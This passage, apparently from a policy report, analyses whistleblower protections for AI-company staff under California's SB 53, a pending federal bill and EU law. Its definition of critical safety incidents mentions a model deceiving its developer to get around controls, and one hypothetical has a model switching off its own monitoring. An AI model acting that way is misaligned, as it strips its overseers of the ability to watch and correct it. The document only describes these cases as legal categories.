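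Publishing such a policy is useful because job applicants can read it before accepting an offer, which nobody could do with OpenAI's exit agreement. Employees can also cite it to their managers, and journalists can compare it with what the company did. But these policies mostly protect reports made inside the company or to the authorities. They don't include the last item in the "Right to Warn" letter, a promise not to retaliate against staff who make confidential information public after other routes have failed.

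A company can change its own policies. Changes to Anthropic's 2024 policy needed approval from its board, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission. This is a better safeguard than letting managers decide, but the board and the Trust are both part of Anthropic's own governance. California law gives employees limited protection if a company withdraws a policy. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), managers sued a telephone company that had promised them job security and withdrawn the promise about six years later. The California Supreme Court held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and leaves vested benefits intact.

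An AI company could probably end a promise about whistleblowing on the same terms, at least for concerns that staff had not yet raised. An employee who had already reported something relying on the promise would have a stronger claim, but only a court could decide how strong. By the time OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers in autumn 2026, California's SB 53 required the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, a duty they could not end by giving notice to their staff.

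## California's frontier AI law and the federal whistleblower bill

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees who report illegal conduct. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, also protects some AI staff who report a danger that breaks no law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers what AI companies must publish and report to the state. Its whistleblower provisions are in a short new chapter of the Labor Code that begins at section 1107. A federal bill from the same year would protect far more people and provide greater remedies to those who win their cases, but Congress has not passed it.

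### Which companies and employees SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 58 days to reach the threshold. Some duties, including the anonymous reporting channel, apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

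Companies rarely publish how much computing power they used. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classified only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. Other companies may have crossed the threshold without announcing it.

Within these companies, only a "covered employee" can use the new protection for reporting dangers. The Legislature defined this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

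- theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to injury or loss of property
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

LawAI thinks this probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety. It could even cover everyone in information security, since they are in some sense responsible for preventing the theft of weights. But a court could limit it to the few people on the safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. Suppose an engineer who maintains the software that delivers a model to customers notices in the logs that the model has been switching off its own monitoring. She may be the first person to see it, but the company could argue that she isn't covered because looking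 for such things was never part of her job.

Frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending an annual letter that each employee acknowledges. A company that sends letters must decide which employees it considers covered, and an employee who received one could later use it as evidence of being covered. A workplace notice leaves open whether most employees are covered.

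The law leaves out independent contractors, although LawAI notes that frontier companies often hire them for important long-term work. It also leaves out the staff of outside evaluators, and its definition does not mention former employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), refers simply to "employees", so someone relying on it could easily think the new protection covered her when it did not.

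### What they may report

SB 53 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

California's law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only foreseeable and material risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escape the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people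 could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

This covers LawAI's biological-weapons example if the employee's job makes her a covered employee. The company might reply that the same information was already in textbooks.

The definition excludes other serious dangers. A chatbot that contributed to psychotic episodes could injure thousands of people without injuring more than 50 in one incident. LawAI also points out that a cyberattack of any size doesn't count if a person directed the model to carry it out.

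The law also does not specify how likely a risk must be to count as "material". Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 1% chance that releasing a model will lead to an incident that kills 10,000 people, while a colleague puts the chance at 0.01%. The researcher doesn't have to be right, but before she speaks she has to guess what a judge would consider reasonable. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will keep people quiet.

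The transparency rules help many more employees. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and no frontier developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking these rules violates state law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it to the government, including those who are not covered employees. Suppose a company's framework promises not to release any model that fails a biological-weapons test, and the company releases one anyway. A junior engineer who tells the Attorney General has to show only that she reasonably believed the company had broken its framework, not that the model is dangerous. Before SB 53, such promises were usually voluntary, so the law seldom protected an employee who reported a broken one.

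The company still writes the framework, though, and a vague one gives employees little to report. The company can also change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

### Who may receive a report

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. She may also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The list does not include journalists or the public, so SB 53 does not protect public warnings. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but this gives nobody a right to speak publicly.

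The Office of Emergency Services is not on the list either, even though companies must send their incident reports there. An employee who reports a violation of law to the office can rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency. If she reports a danger that breaks no law, neither provision seems to protect her.

Under SB 53, she would be safer warning the Attorney General, but the Attorney General may not be able to do anything about the danger. LawAI observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

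### Contracts and the anonymous channel

A frontier developer may not make, enforce or enter into any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. By including contracts, the California Legislature filled the gap in section 1102.5. Another provision of SB 53 forbids entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report under section 1102.5. That provision does not ban enforcing such a contract, so a company might argue that it may still enforce one signed in 2025.

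The new chapter also omits the exclusion in section 1102.5 for employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets. A company that dismissed a covered employee for giving secret test results to the Attorney General would have a weaker defense under SB 53 than under section 1102.5.

None of this stops a company from restricting public criticism. SB 53 alone would not prevent OpenAI from bringing back a lifelong non-disparagement clause if the clause exempted reports to the listed recipients.

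Large frontier developers must also run an internal process that lets covered employees report anonymously. The company must update the person who reported every month on its investigation and any action it has taken, so it needs a way to contact people without knowing their names. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company need not share it with that person, but the law does not expressly forbid sharing it. The law also sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a company could tell the employee every month for a year that the report is still under review.

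LawAI found that SB 53 lets an employee use the channel if she believes *in good faith* that there is a danger or violation, but protects her from retaliation only if she also had *reasonable cause* to believe it. If the company works out who she is, she could lose her job over an honest but poorly founded report.

### Proof, remedies and the first year

The employee gets the same favourable burden of proof as in *Lawson*, and a court may award her attorney's fees if she wins.

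She can also ask a court for an injunction while the case continues, which could keep her in her job. She only needs to show reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the law, and the court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. The order stays in force even if the company appeals. This could help her more than a larger award years later, because she would keep her salary and possibly the shares that vest during the lawsuit. The company may still discipline her for unrelated conduct, but the two sides would probably argue about what counts as unrelated.

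The law is weaker at deterring retaliation. LawAI calls the $10,000 penalty for retaliation "meagre" and contrasts it with the penalties of up to $1 million that a large frontier developer faces for breaking SB 53's publication and reporting rules. At those maximums, the penalties for retaliating against 100 employees would equal the penalty for failing to publish one safety document, though damages and legal fees would add to the cost of retaliation.

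No lawsuit, ruling or enforcement action under the whistleblower chapter appears to have become public in its first eleven months. Employees may still have reported concerns, since their reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report that gives only anonymised, aggregated information about them, so the public may learn how many people came forward but not what they said. The Attorney General may also pass individual reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies.

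### The charge that the protection is an illusion

The Legislature narrowed the whistleblower provisions before passing them. An earlier version, described in an analysis prepared for the Legislature, protected "an employee" who reported that the developer's activities posed a "critical risk" or that it had made misleading statements about managing that risk. The final law protects only covered employees, and requires a specific and substantial danger as well as a catastrophic risk. But it also protects reports of any violation of the transparency rules, not just misleading statements. The Legislature was still amending the bill on 5 September, 24 days before Newsom signed it (California Legislature, 2025).

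Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The criticism is fair for contractors, whatever they see, and for engineers outside the safety team who see a danger that breaks no law, but it is too harsh on the law as a whole. Any employee can now report a developer for breaking its safety framework, and safety staff can report some dangers that no earlier California law let them raise with confidence.

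One reason for a narrow law is to protect trade secrets and dangerous technical details. The Legislature noted that employees' reports could contain information that would threaten public safety if it became public. LawAI acknowledges another reason: the staff responsible for handling these incidents are probably best placed to assess the risks, so limiting protection to them should produce better-informed reports.

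Secrecy is a poor reason to limit which employees can make a report, though it is a good reason to limit who receives it. A secret document given to the Attorney General is equally safe whether it comes from a product engineer or a safety researcher. The risk of unfounded reports is relevant to who may report, but the requirement of reasonable cause already addresses much of it. The Legislature could have protected every employee who reported to the Attorney General without letting any more secrets reach the public.

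### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Charles Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements in 2024, introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. The bill, S.1792 in the Senate and H.R.3460 in the House, has no computing threshold. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any employer whose work involves AI, so it would protect a contractor who found a fault in a hospital's diagnostic software as well as a researcher at OpenAI. It would exclude common products that contain AI, such as word processors.

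The bill protects reports of two kinds of problem. One is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or otherwise. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, described weak access controls at the company to a Senate subcommittee in 2024. His testimony would fit this definition well, and the bill covers both former employees and reports to Congress.

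The federal bill defines an "AI violation" as either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond" when AI poses a substantial and specific danger to national security or to the public's health or safety. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and isn't limited to a list of catastrophes. An employee worried that chatbots contribute to psychosis could rely on it if she could show that her belief was reasonable.

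The federal bill would protect employees who report to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act. Like California's law, it would not protect employees who go to the press.

Under the federal bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill borrows the department's procedure for retaliation complaints by airline workers, including a burden of proof much like the one in *Lawson*.

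That procedure gives a worker only 90 days to complain to the department, and the bill sets no other deadline for this step. The time limits for suing are much longer: six years from the retaliation, three years from when the employee learned the relevant facts, and never more than ten years. But they wouldn't help a worker who missed the 90-day deadline, because she can't sue without having complained to the department. They are also badly drafted. Read literally, they bar a suit that misses either the six-year or the three-year limit, but then the ten-year limit would never matter. A court might therefore let her use whichever of those two limits ends later.

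An employee who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force her into private arbitration first.

### What the AI Whistleblower Initiative would change

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that helps insiders at AI companies, published an analysis of the bill on 15 July 2026 with researchers from the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank. In the analysis, titled *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) urge Congress to pass the bill, preferably with amendments.

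Gitau and colleagues are concerned about outside evaluators. A researcher at an evaluation organisation may test an unreleased model and discover that the developer reported only the flattering results, or designed a test so that it would miss a dangerous ability. Often the developer pays neither her nor her employer. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work, so the developer would not count as her employer and she would have no claim against it. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. They also want the ban on retaliation to apply to any organisation that can influence her work on the project under a contract. Without this second change, a developer could ask the evaluation organisation to take her off the project, and she would have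 a claim only against her own employer.

The bill also protects reports of illegal conduct only if the conduct violates federal law. States have been writing AI rules faster than Congress, and an employee who reported a violation of SB 53 would have no federal protection on that ground, though she might still qualify if the violation involved a substantial danger. The gap is modest in California, because section 1102.5 already protects reports of state-law violations. But LawAI notes that the California Labor Code governs only employees whose contracts are under California law, so an engineer in another state who reported the same violation might have to rely on a weaker law in that state. Gitau and colleagues would extend the federal bill to cover violations of state AI laws and protect reports to state regulators.

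They also want to delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, while the company could cite even a superficial response as a defence. This somewhat overstates the burden. The bill protects reports of conduct that the employee *reasonably believes* is an AI violation, so she would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. But people who find a danger often don't learn what managers did about it, which makes even a reasonable belief hard to form. Deleting the phrase would remove that difficulty, and would also extend the law to more disagreements between colleagues about risk.

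The federal bill doubles back pay but doesn't make clear whether that includes unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which engineers at Anthropic had median total pay of about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Suppose an engineer earning that much, half of it in equity, is fired and spends a year out of work. If a court counts her equity as back pay, she gets about $1.1 million. If it counts only her salary, she gets $557,000, which is what she would have earned anyway. Other damages might make up some of the difference, but she couldn't be sure of that before she reported.

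Sayidali and colleagues make several other proposals that would make retaliation riskier for companies, including a civil penalty of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation ($200 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue) and a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. As an example of why the presumption might help, they cite OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The presumption would not have settled who was right, but it would have required OpenAI to produce its evidence first.

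Gitau and colleagues also propose court orders that would protect an employee's job during the case. The federal bill may need this less than they suggest, because the airline procedure already lets the Department of Labor order reinstatement after a preliminary finding of reasonable cause. Many AI researchers can stay in the United States only while an employer sponsors them, so a dismissal may also force them to leave the country. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill mentions this problem. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such workers stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending.

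The federal bill is weaker than SB 53 on gagging clauses. An employer could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who made a protected report, but it would face no penalty for making people sign one. Staff who did not know their rights might obey it. Gitau and colleagues propose adding a ban on impeding reports, modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17.

Their most radical proposal is to protect some public disclosures. An employee could go public if official channels had failed to act within a reasonable time, if using them would be futile or lead to retaliation, or if the danger was serious and imminent. The protection would not cover classified information. They accept that direct public disclosure would be a new kind of right in the United States, though other jurisdictions protect it in some circumstances. This would meet the "Right to Warn" signatories' fourth request. A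 court could decide whether the channels had failed, but only after the disclosure, when nobody could take it back if it turned out to be unjustified and dangerous.

### The bill's prospects in Congress

The bill has had plenty of support but little formal progress. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, 22 groups wrote in favour of the bill to Bill Cassidy, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. A year after Grassley introduced the bill, the legislative database BillTrack50 still showed its referral to that committee as the last action.

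In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the federal whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, which avoids the usual debate and votes but which any one senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported the attempt and said the bill was still pending in November, but didn't name any objector or give a reason. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that it was also unclear whether senators could even introduce a broader bipartisan AI safety bill before the November elections.

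Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress sits in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Four of the Senate bill's seven sponsors are Democrats, so it should get more support in committee, and its chances of passing look better. But passage is still far from certain, because 56 senators are four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto the bill. He has rejected calls for AI regulation and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A whistleblower law would probably meet less resistance than limits on development,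 because it doesn't restrict what companies may build.

### The FRONTIER Act and the laws of other states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so its future also depends on a second bill in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the largest models to publish safety information, report incidents and submit to independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's development work when there is an imminent catastrophic risk.

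The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer discussion draft that would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The draft would leave in place general laws on subjects such as consumer protection and civil rights, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois "would be federalized".

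Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it applies to every industry, but SB 53's whistleblower chapter would be more vulnerable because it applies only to AI developers. A company could argue that the chapter is part of the state's regulation of model development, and an employee could reply that it regulates only how companies treat their staff.

Even if the chapter survived, it might protect employees much less than it does now. If federal law displaced SB 53's transparency rules, companies could no longer violate them, so employees would have no violations to report. Federal rules could fill some of the gap. Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal law, so a Californian employee who reported a breach of the FRONTIER Act would have much the same protection as one who now reports a breach of SB 53. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend similar protection to the rest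 of the country. If both bills passed, it would therefore matter much less that the whistleblower bill doesn't address state law. If only the FRONTIER Act passed, staff outside California could be worse protected than those inside it.

The federal bill may now be less likely to override state law. Lau and colleagues cited a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it to override only state laws less stringent than its own rules, and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Under that version, California's protections would have a good chance of surviving unless Congress enacted stronger ones.

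New York and Illinois also have frontier safety laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but AI staff there can rely on older and broader whistleblower laws. New York's general law protects employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which LawAI notes can include significant harm to just one person. Illinois protects employees who report a similar danger. The RAISE Act appears to add no whistleblower protection, and it is less clear whether SB 315 does. On paper, an ordinary software engineer who fears that a model will kill ten people is better protected in New York than in California, where most of the leading developers are.

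The table compares the two California provisions with the federal bill as Grassley introduced it.

| | SB 53 whistleblower chapter | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Labor Code 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Pending in Congress | In force since 1984, amended since |
| Employers | Developers that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model | Almost any employer whose work involves AI | All public and private employers |
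| People protected | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees |
| Dangers that break no law | Only catastrophic risks | Failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses | Not covered |
| Violations of law | SB 53's transparency rules | Federal law connected with AI | Federal, state and local law |
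| Outside recipients | Attorney General or a federal authority | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Any government or law enforcement agency |
| Press and public | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Gagging terms | Bans rules, policies and contracts that prevent reports | Employees cannot waive their rights, but no ban on gagging terms | Bans rules, regulations and policies; does not mention contracts |
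| Burden of proof | Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence from the employer | Much the same | Same as SB 53 |
| Main remedies | Damages, attorney's fees, injunction during the case | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal costs | Damages, attorney's fees, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| Anonymous internal channel | Required of large frontier developers | Not required | Not required |

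## European whistleblower law applied to AI

The European Union protects AI whistleblowers through a general law, the Whistleblower Directive. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered reports that a company has broken the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Directive protects a wider range of people than SB 53 does, and unlike SB 53 or the federal bill, it sometimes protects people who go to the press. Its main weakness is that it mostly helps people employed in Europe, while most of the leading developers are in California.

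### How the Directive reaches AI companies

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) set a minimum standard for national whistleblower laws and required member states to pass them by December 2021. Those laws protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, public health and data protection. Article 87 of the 2024 AI Act provides that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them.

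The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, took effect in August 2025, but Article 87 did not apply until a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened a reporting channel for AI insiders. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* reported that the Commission warned insiders they had no legal protection yet if they broke a non-disclosure agreement to use the channel. But the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the Directive already covered the AI Act because the Act is a product-safety law.

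In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the digital omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows no change to Article 87 or its starting date of 2 August 2026. The omnibus did postpone most requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, an employee who reports that such software does not meet those requirements will struggle to name a rule her employer has broken. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) notes that the omnibus did not delay the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. But models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

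An employee who suffers retaliation would normally sue under national law, which may not mention the AI Act. In a guide for potential whistleblowers written before August 2026, Koivula and Koch warned that member states had not yet added the Act to their whistleblower laws and that some might be late. This gap matters because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private party. The employee could argue that Article 87 of the Act is part of a regulation, which binds companies directly, and her employer could answer that the article only refers back to a directive. A national court would have to decide, probably after asking the Court of Justice.

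### Who can report, and what

The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work. They include employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and anyone working under a contractor or supplier. Former staff are also protected, as are job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. Protection extends to colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report, and to "facilitators", who help someone report in a work-related context. Koivula and Koch point out that a facilitator must be an individual, so a support organisation does not qualify.

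Staff of outside evaluators are probably protected too. The Directive covers information about any organisation a person deals with through work, so an evaluator's employee can report a developer that does not employ her. It also protects the organisation she works for and counts the early cancellation of a contract as retaliation. If a developer cancelled its contract with an evaluator because one of the evaluator's researchers had reported a breach, both the researcher and the evaluator could have a claim.

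To be protected, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach the Directive covers. She can report a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to, an attempt to conceal a breach, or conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking its wording. For example, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk (large-scale risk to things such as public health or security) if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. An engineer could report a company that had split up a training run on paper to stay below that figure. Member states must penalise people who knowingly make false reports, but someone who makes an honest mistake on reasonable grounds keeps her protection.

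### Channels and deadlines

Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel for reporting wrongdoing. An impartial person or department must acknowledge each report within seven days. Within three months of the acknowledgement, they must tell the employee what the company has done or plans to do. The channel must be open to the company's own workers, and the company can choose to open it to contractors and former staff.

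An employee may go straight to a public authority without reporting internally first. Member states must encourage internal reporting first when it would work and carries no risk of retaliation, but they can't make it a condition of protection. The authority must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. If an engineer reports a concern about an unreleased model, the company could easily release it before she receives feedback.

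The Directive lets each member state decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. In this respect it is weaker than SB 53, which requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel. But someone who reports anonymously and is later identified has the same protection as someone who gave her name.

### When someone may go public

Article 15 protects people who disclose a breach to the public in three situations.

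The first case in which the EU Whistleblower Directive protects a worker who goes public is when official channels have failed. She must have reported to an authority, whether or not she first reported internally, and seen no "appropriate action" within the time allowed for feedback. The Directive defines feedback as information about action taken *or envisaged*, so an authority could meet its deadline by replying that it plans to investigate. It is unclear whether such a plan would count as appropriate action.

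A whistleblower may also go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. This could cover an engineer who learns that her company will release a model's weights in two days, although the model has failed its biological-weapons test and the company has added no safeguards. The release would risk irreversible damage because nobody can recall weights after people have downloaded them.

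The last situation arises when she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because the company might destroy the evidence or the authority is involved. Fear of her manager's reaction to an internal complaint would not be enough, since she could avoid that by going to the authority.

These conditions come close to what the "Right to Warn" signatories asked companies in 2024 to accept voluntarily. But the disclosure must reveal a breach of law, and the Directive shields an engineer from liability only for information that she reasonably believes is necessary to reveal it. She could probably publish the fact that a model failed a biological-weapons test, but not the model's answers. Koivula and Koch add that member states have written this part of the Directive into national law in different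 ways, often with restrictions that make publication a last resort. Depending on the country, an engineer could therefore lose her protection because of when she published.

### Proof, contracts and trade secrets

Under Article 21, an employee who sues only has to show that she made a report and suffered harm, such as dismissal. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds".

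This is a better starting point for employees than the test in *Lawson*, because they do not have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer's burden may be lighter in Europe, though, because the Directive sets no standard of proof, while California sets a high one. Koivula and Koch read the rule as requiring the employer to show that its action was unrelated to the report. On that reading, a real but minor breach of office rules would not justify a dismissal if the company was also punishing the employee for the report.

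Article 24 prevents people from signing these rights away. An exit agreement like the one OpenAI used until 2024 could not stop a former employee in Paris from reporting a breach of the AI Act. If the company cancelled her vested shares because of her report, that would probably be retaliation, since the Directive lists financial loss as an example. Barring her from selling them might also be retaliation, as "disadvantageous" treatment. But if she told a newspaper that the company was reckless, without revealing a breach, the Directive would not protect her, and she would have to rely on national contract law.

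The Directive also treats disclosing a trade secret as lawful if the report meets the Directive's conditions. It goes further than the American trade-secret immunity because it can cover publication and also protects people from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. An engineer who copied a test report from a shared folder would usually be protected, but one who broke into a colleague's account might not be.

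National law determines what a successful claim is worth. The Directive calls for full compensation and for temporary court orders while a case continues, but it sets no amounts and offers no financial rewards. National laws also vary in quality. Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 Commission report that found several countries needed to improve both the range of breaches their laws covered and their measures against retaliation. In 2025, the Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for passing its law late.

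### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has run a whistleblower channel since November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone professionally connected to a provider of such models, or of certain AI systems, can send a report and supporting documents in any official EU language. They can remain anonymous while using a secure inbox to follow the report's progress and answer questions.

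According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office has promised to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days, decide within fourteen whether the case falls within its powers, and then give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI, which advised the AI Office on the channel's policies, says that only three designated staff members receive reports and that they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI acknowledges that it can't verify how well these protections work in practice.

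The employer may still work out who made the report, especially if the AI Office asks the company for a document that few people have seen. An employee can reduce this risk by describing the problem in general terms, though that also gives investigators less information.

The AI Office can do much more with a report than California's Attorney General. It can demand a company's safety documentation, test a model itself, and request access to the model and its source code. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million. Under the official text of the EU's omnibus, the AI Office can also inspect companies that build products on their own models, including by entering their premises and questioning staff. The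 premises must be in the EU, so an inspector could visit a company's Dublin office but not the San Francisco office where it trained the model.

There appear to be no public figures on how many people have used the tool, and no publicly known investigations that began with a report through it. The AI Office gained its power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, so it is too early to conclude much from this.

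People with no professional connection to a company must use a separate complaints tool, which requires them to identify themselves. Help Net Security notes that this tool does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build on another company's model have their own channel for those complaints.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture". One of the Code's examples, which the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) cites, is telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and making it easy to find, for instance on its website.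 Another, which ASIS International mentions, is having internal reporting channels that people use and that the company responds to properly.

The Code also gives non-retaliation as an example. A signatory should not dismiss, demote, sue or otherwise harm a worker for giving the authorities information about systemic risks from its models, if the worker has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Because this example covers information about risks and does not require a breach of law, it could cover warnings that the Directive does not.

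The Code's promise of non-retaliation is still weak. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, and Meta refused to in 2025. Even for signatories, the Code presents non-retaliation as one example of a healthy culture, not as a separate commitment. The worker is not a party to the Code, so she probably could not sue a company for breaking it. She could report a breach to the AI Office, which monitors whether signatories follow the Code, but it has no power to reinstate her.

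### An engineer in San Francisco

Suppose an engineer works in San Francisco for an American developer, under a contract governed by California law. She discovers that the developer protects the weights of its most capable model poorly against theft. The company sells access to the model in the EU, so it must comply with Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk.

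An employee in California can use the AI Office's tool with the same promises of confidentiality and anonymity as someone in Paris, and the AI Office can investigate the company wherever she lives. But AIWI states that she will not receive the EU's protection against retaliation. If the company identifies and fires her, she will have to sue in the United States.

American law may not do much to protect a California employee who reports her company to a European regulator. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code does not cover breaches of EU law, and neither SB 53 nor the federal trade-secret immunity covers reports to European regulators. If she sent the regulator confidential documents, the company could therefore dismiss her and perhaps sue her.

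She could reduce the danger by also reporting in the United States. If the poor security violates the company's published safety framework, she can report the violation to the Attorney General, and section 1102.5 will protect that report. AIWI suggests the SEC's whistleblower programme might also protect her if the company had materially misled its shareholders, though she would need to follow a separate procedure. Neither route would necessarily protect her report to the AI Office, and a company that learned of both reports could claim it had fired her only for the one to the AI Office. Talking to an American lawyer first is the safest step, since the trade-secret immunity does cover that conversation.

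An employment link to Europe would change the engineer's position. Koivula and Koch write that protection covers someone based in the EU even under a non-EU contract, and someone based elsewhere under an EU contract. The first claim is safer, because under EU rules a choice of foreign law can't remove the mandatory protections of the country where an employee normally works. The engineer could therefore rely on Irish law if she worked in the company's Dublin office, even if her contract named California law. If she worked in San Francisco under an Irish contract, a court would first have to decide whether it could hear her case and whether Irish whistleblower law applied to a dismissal in California.

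### Dangers outside the AI Act

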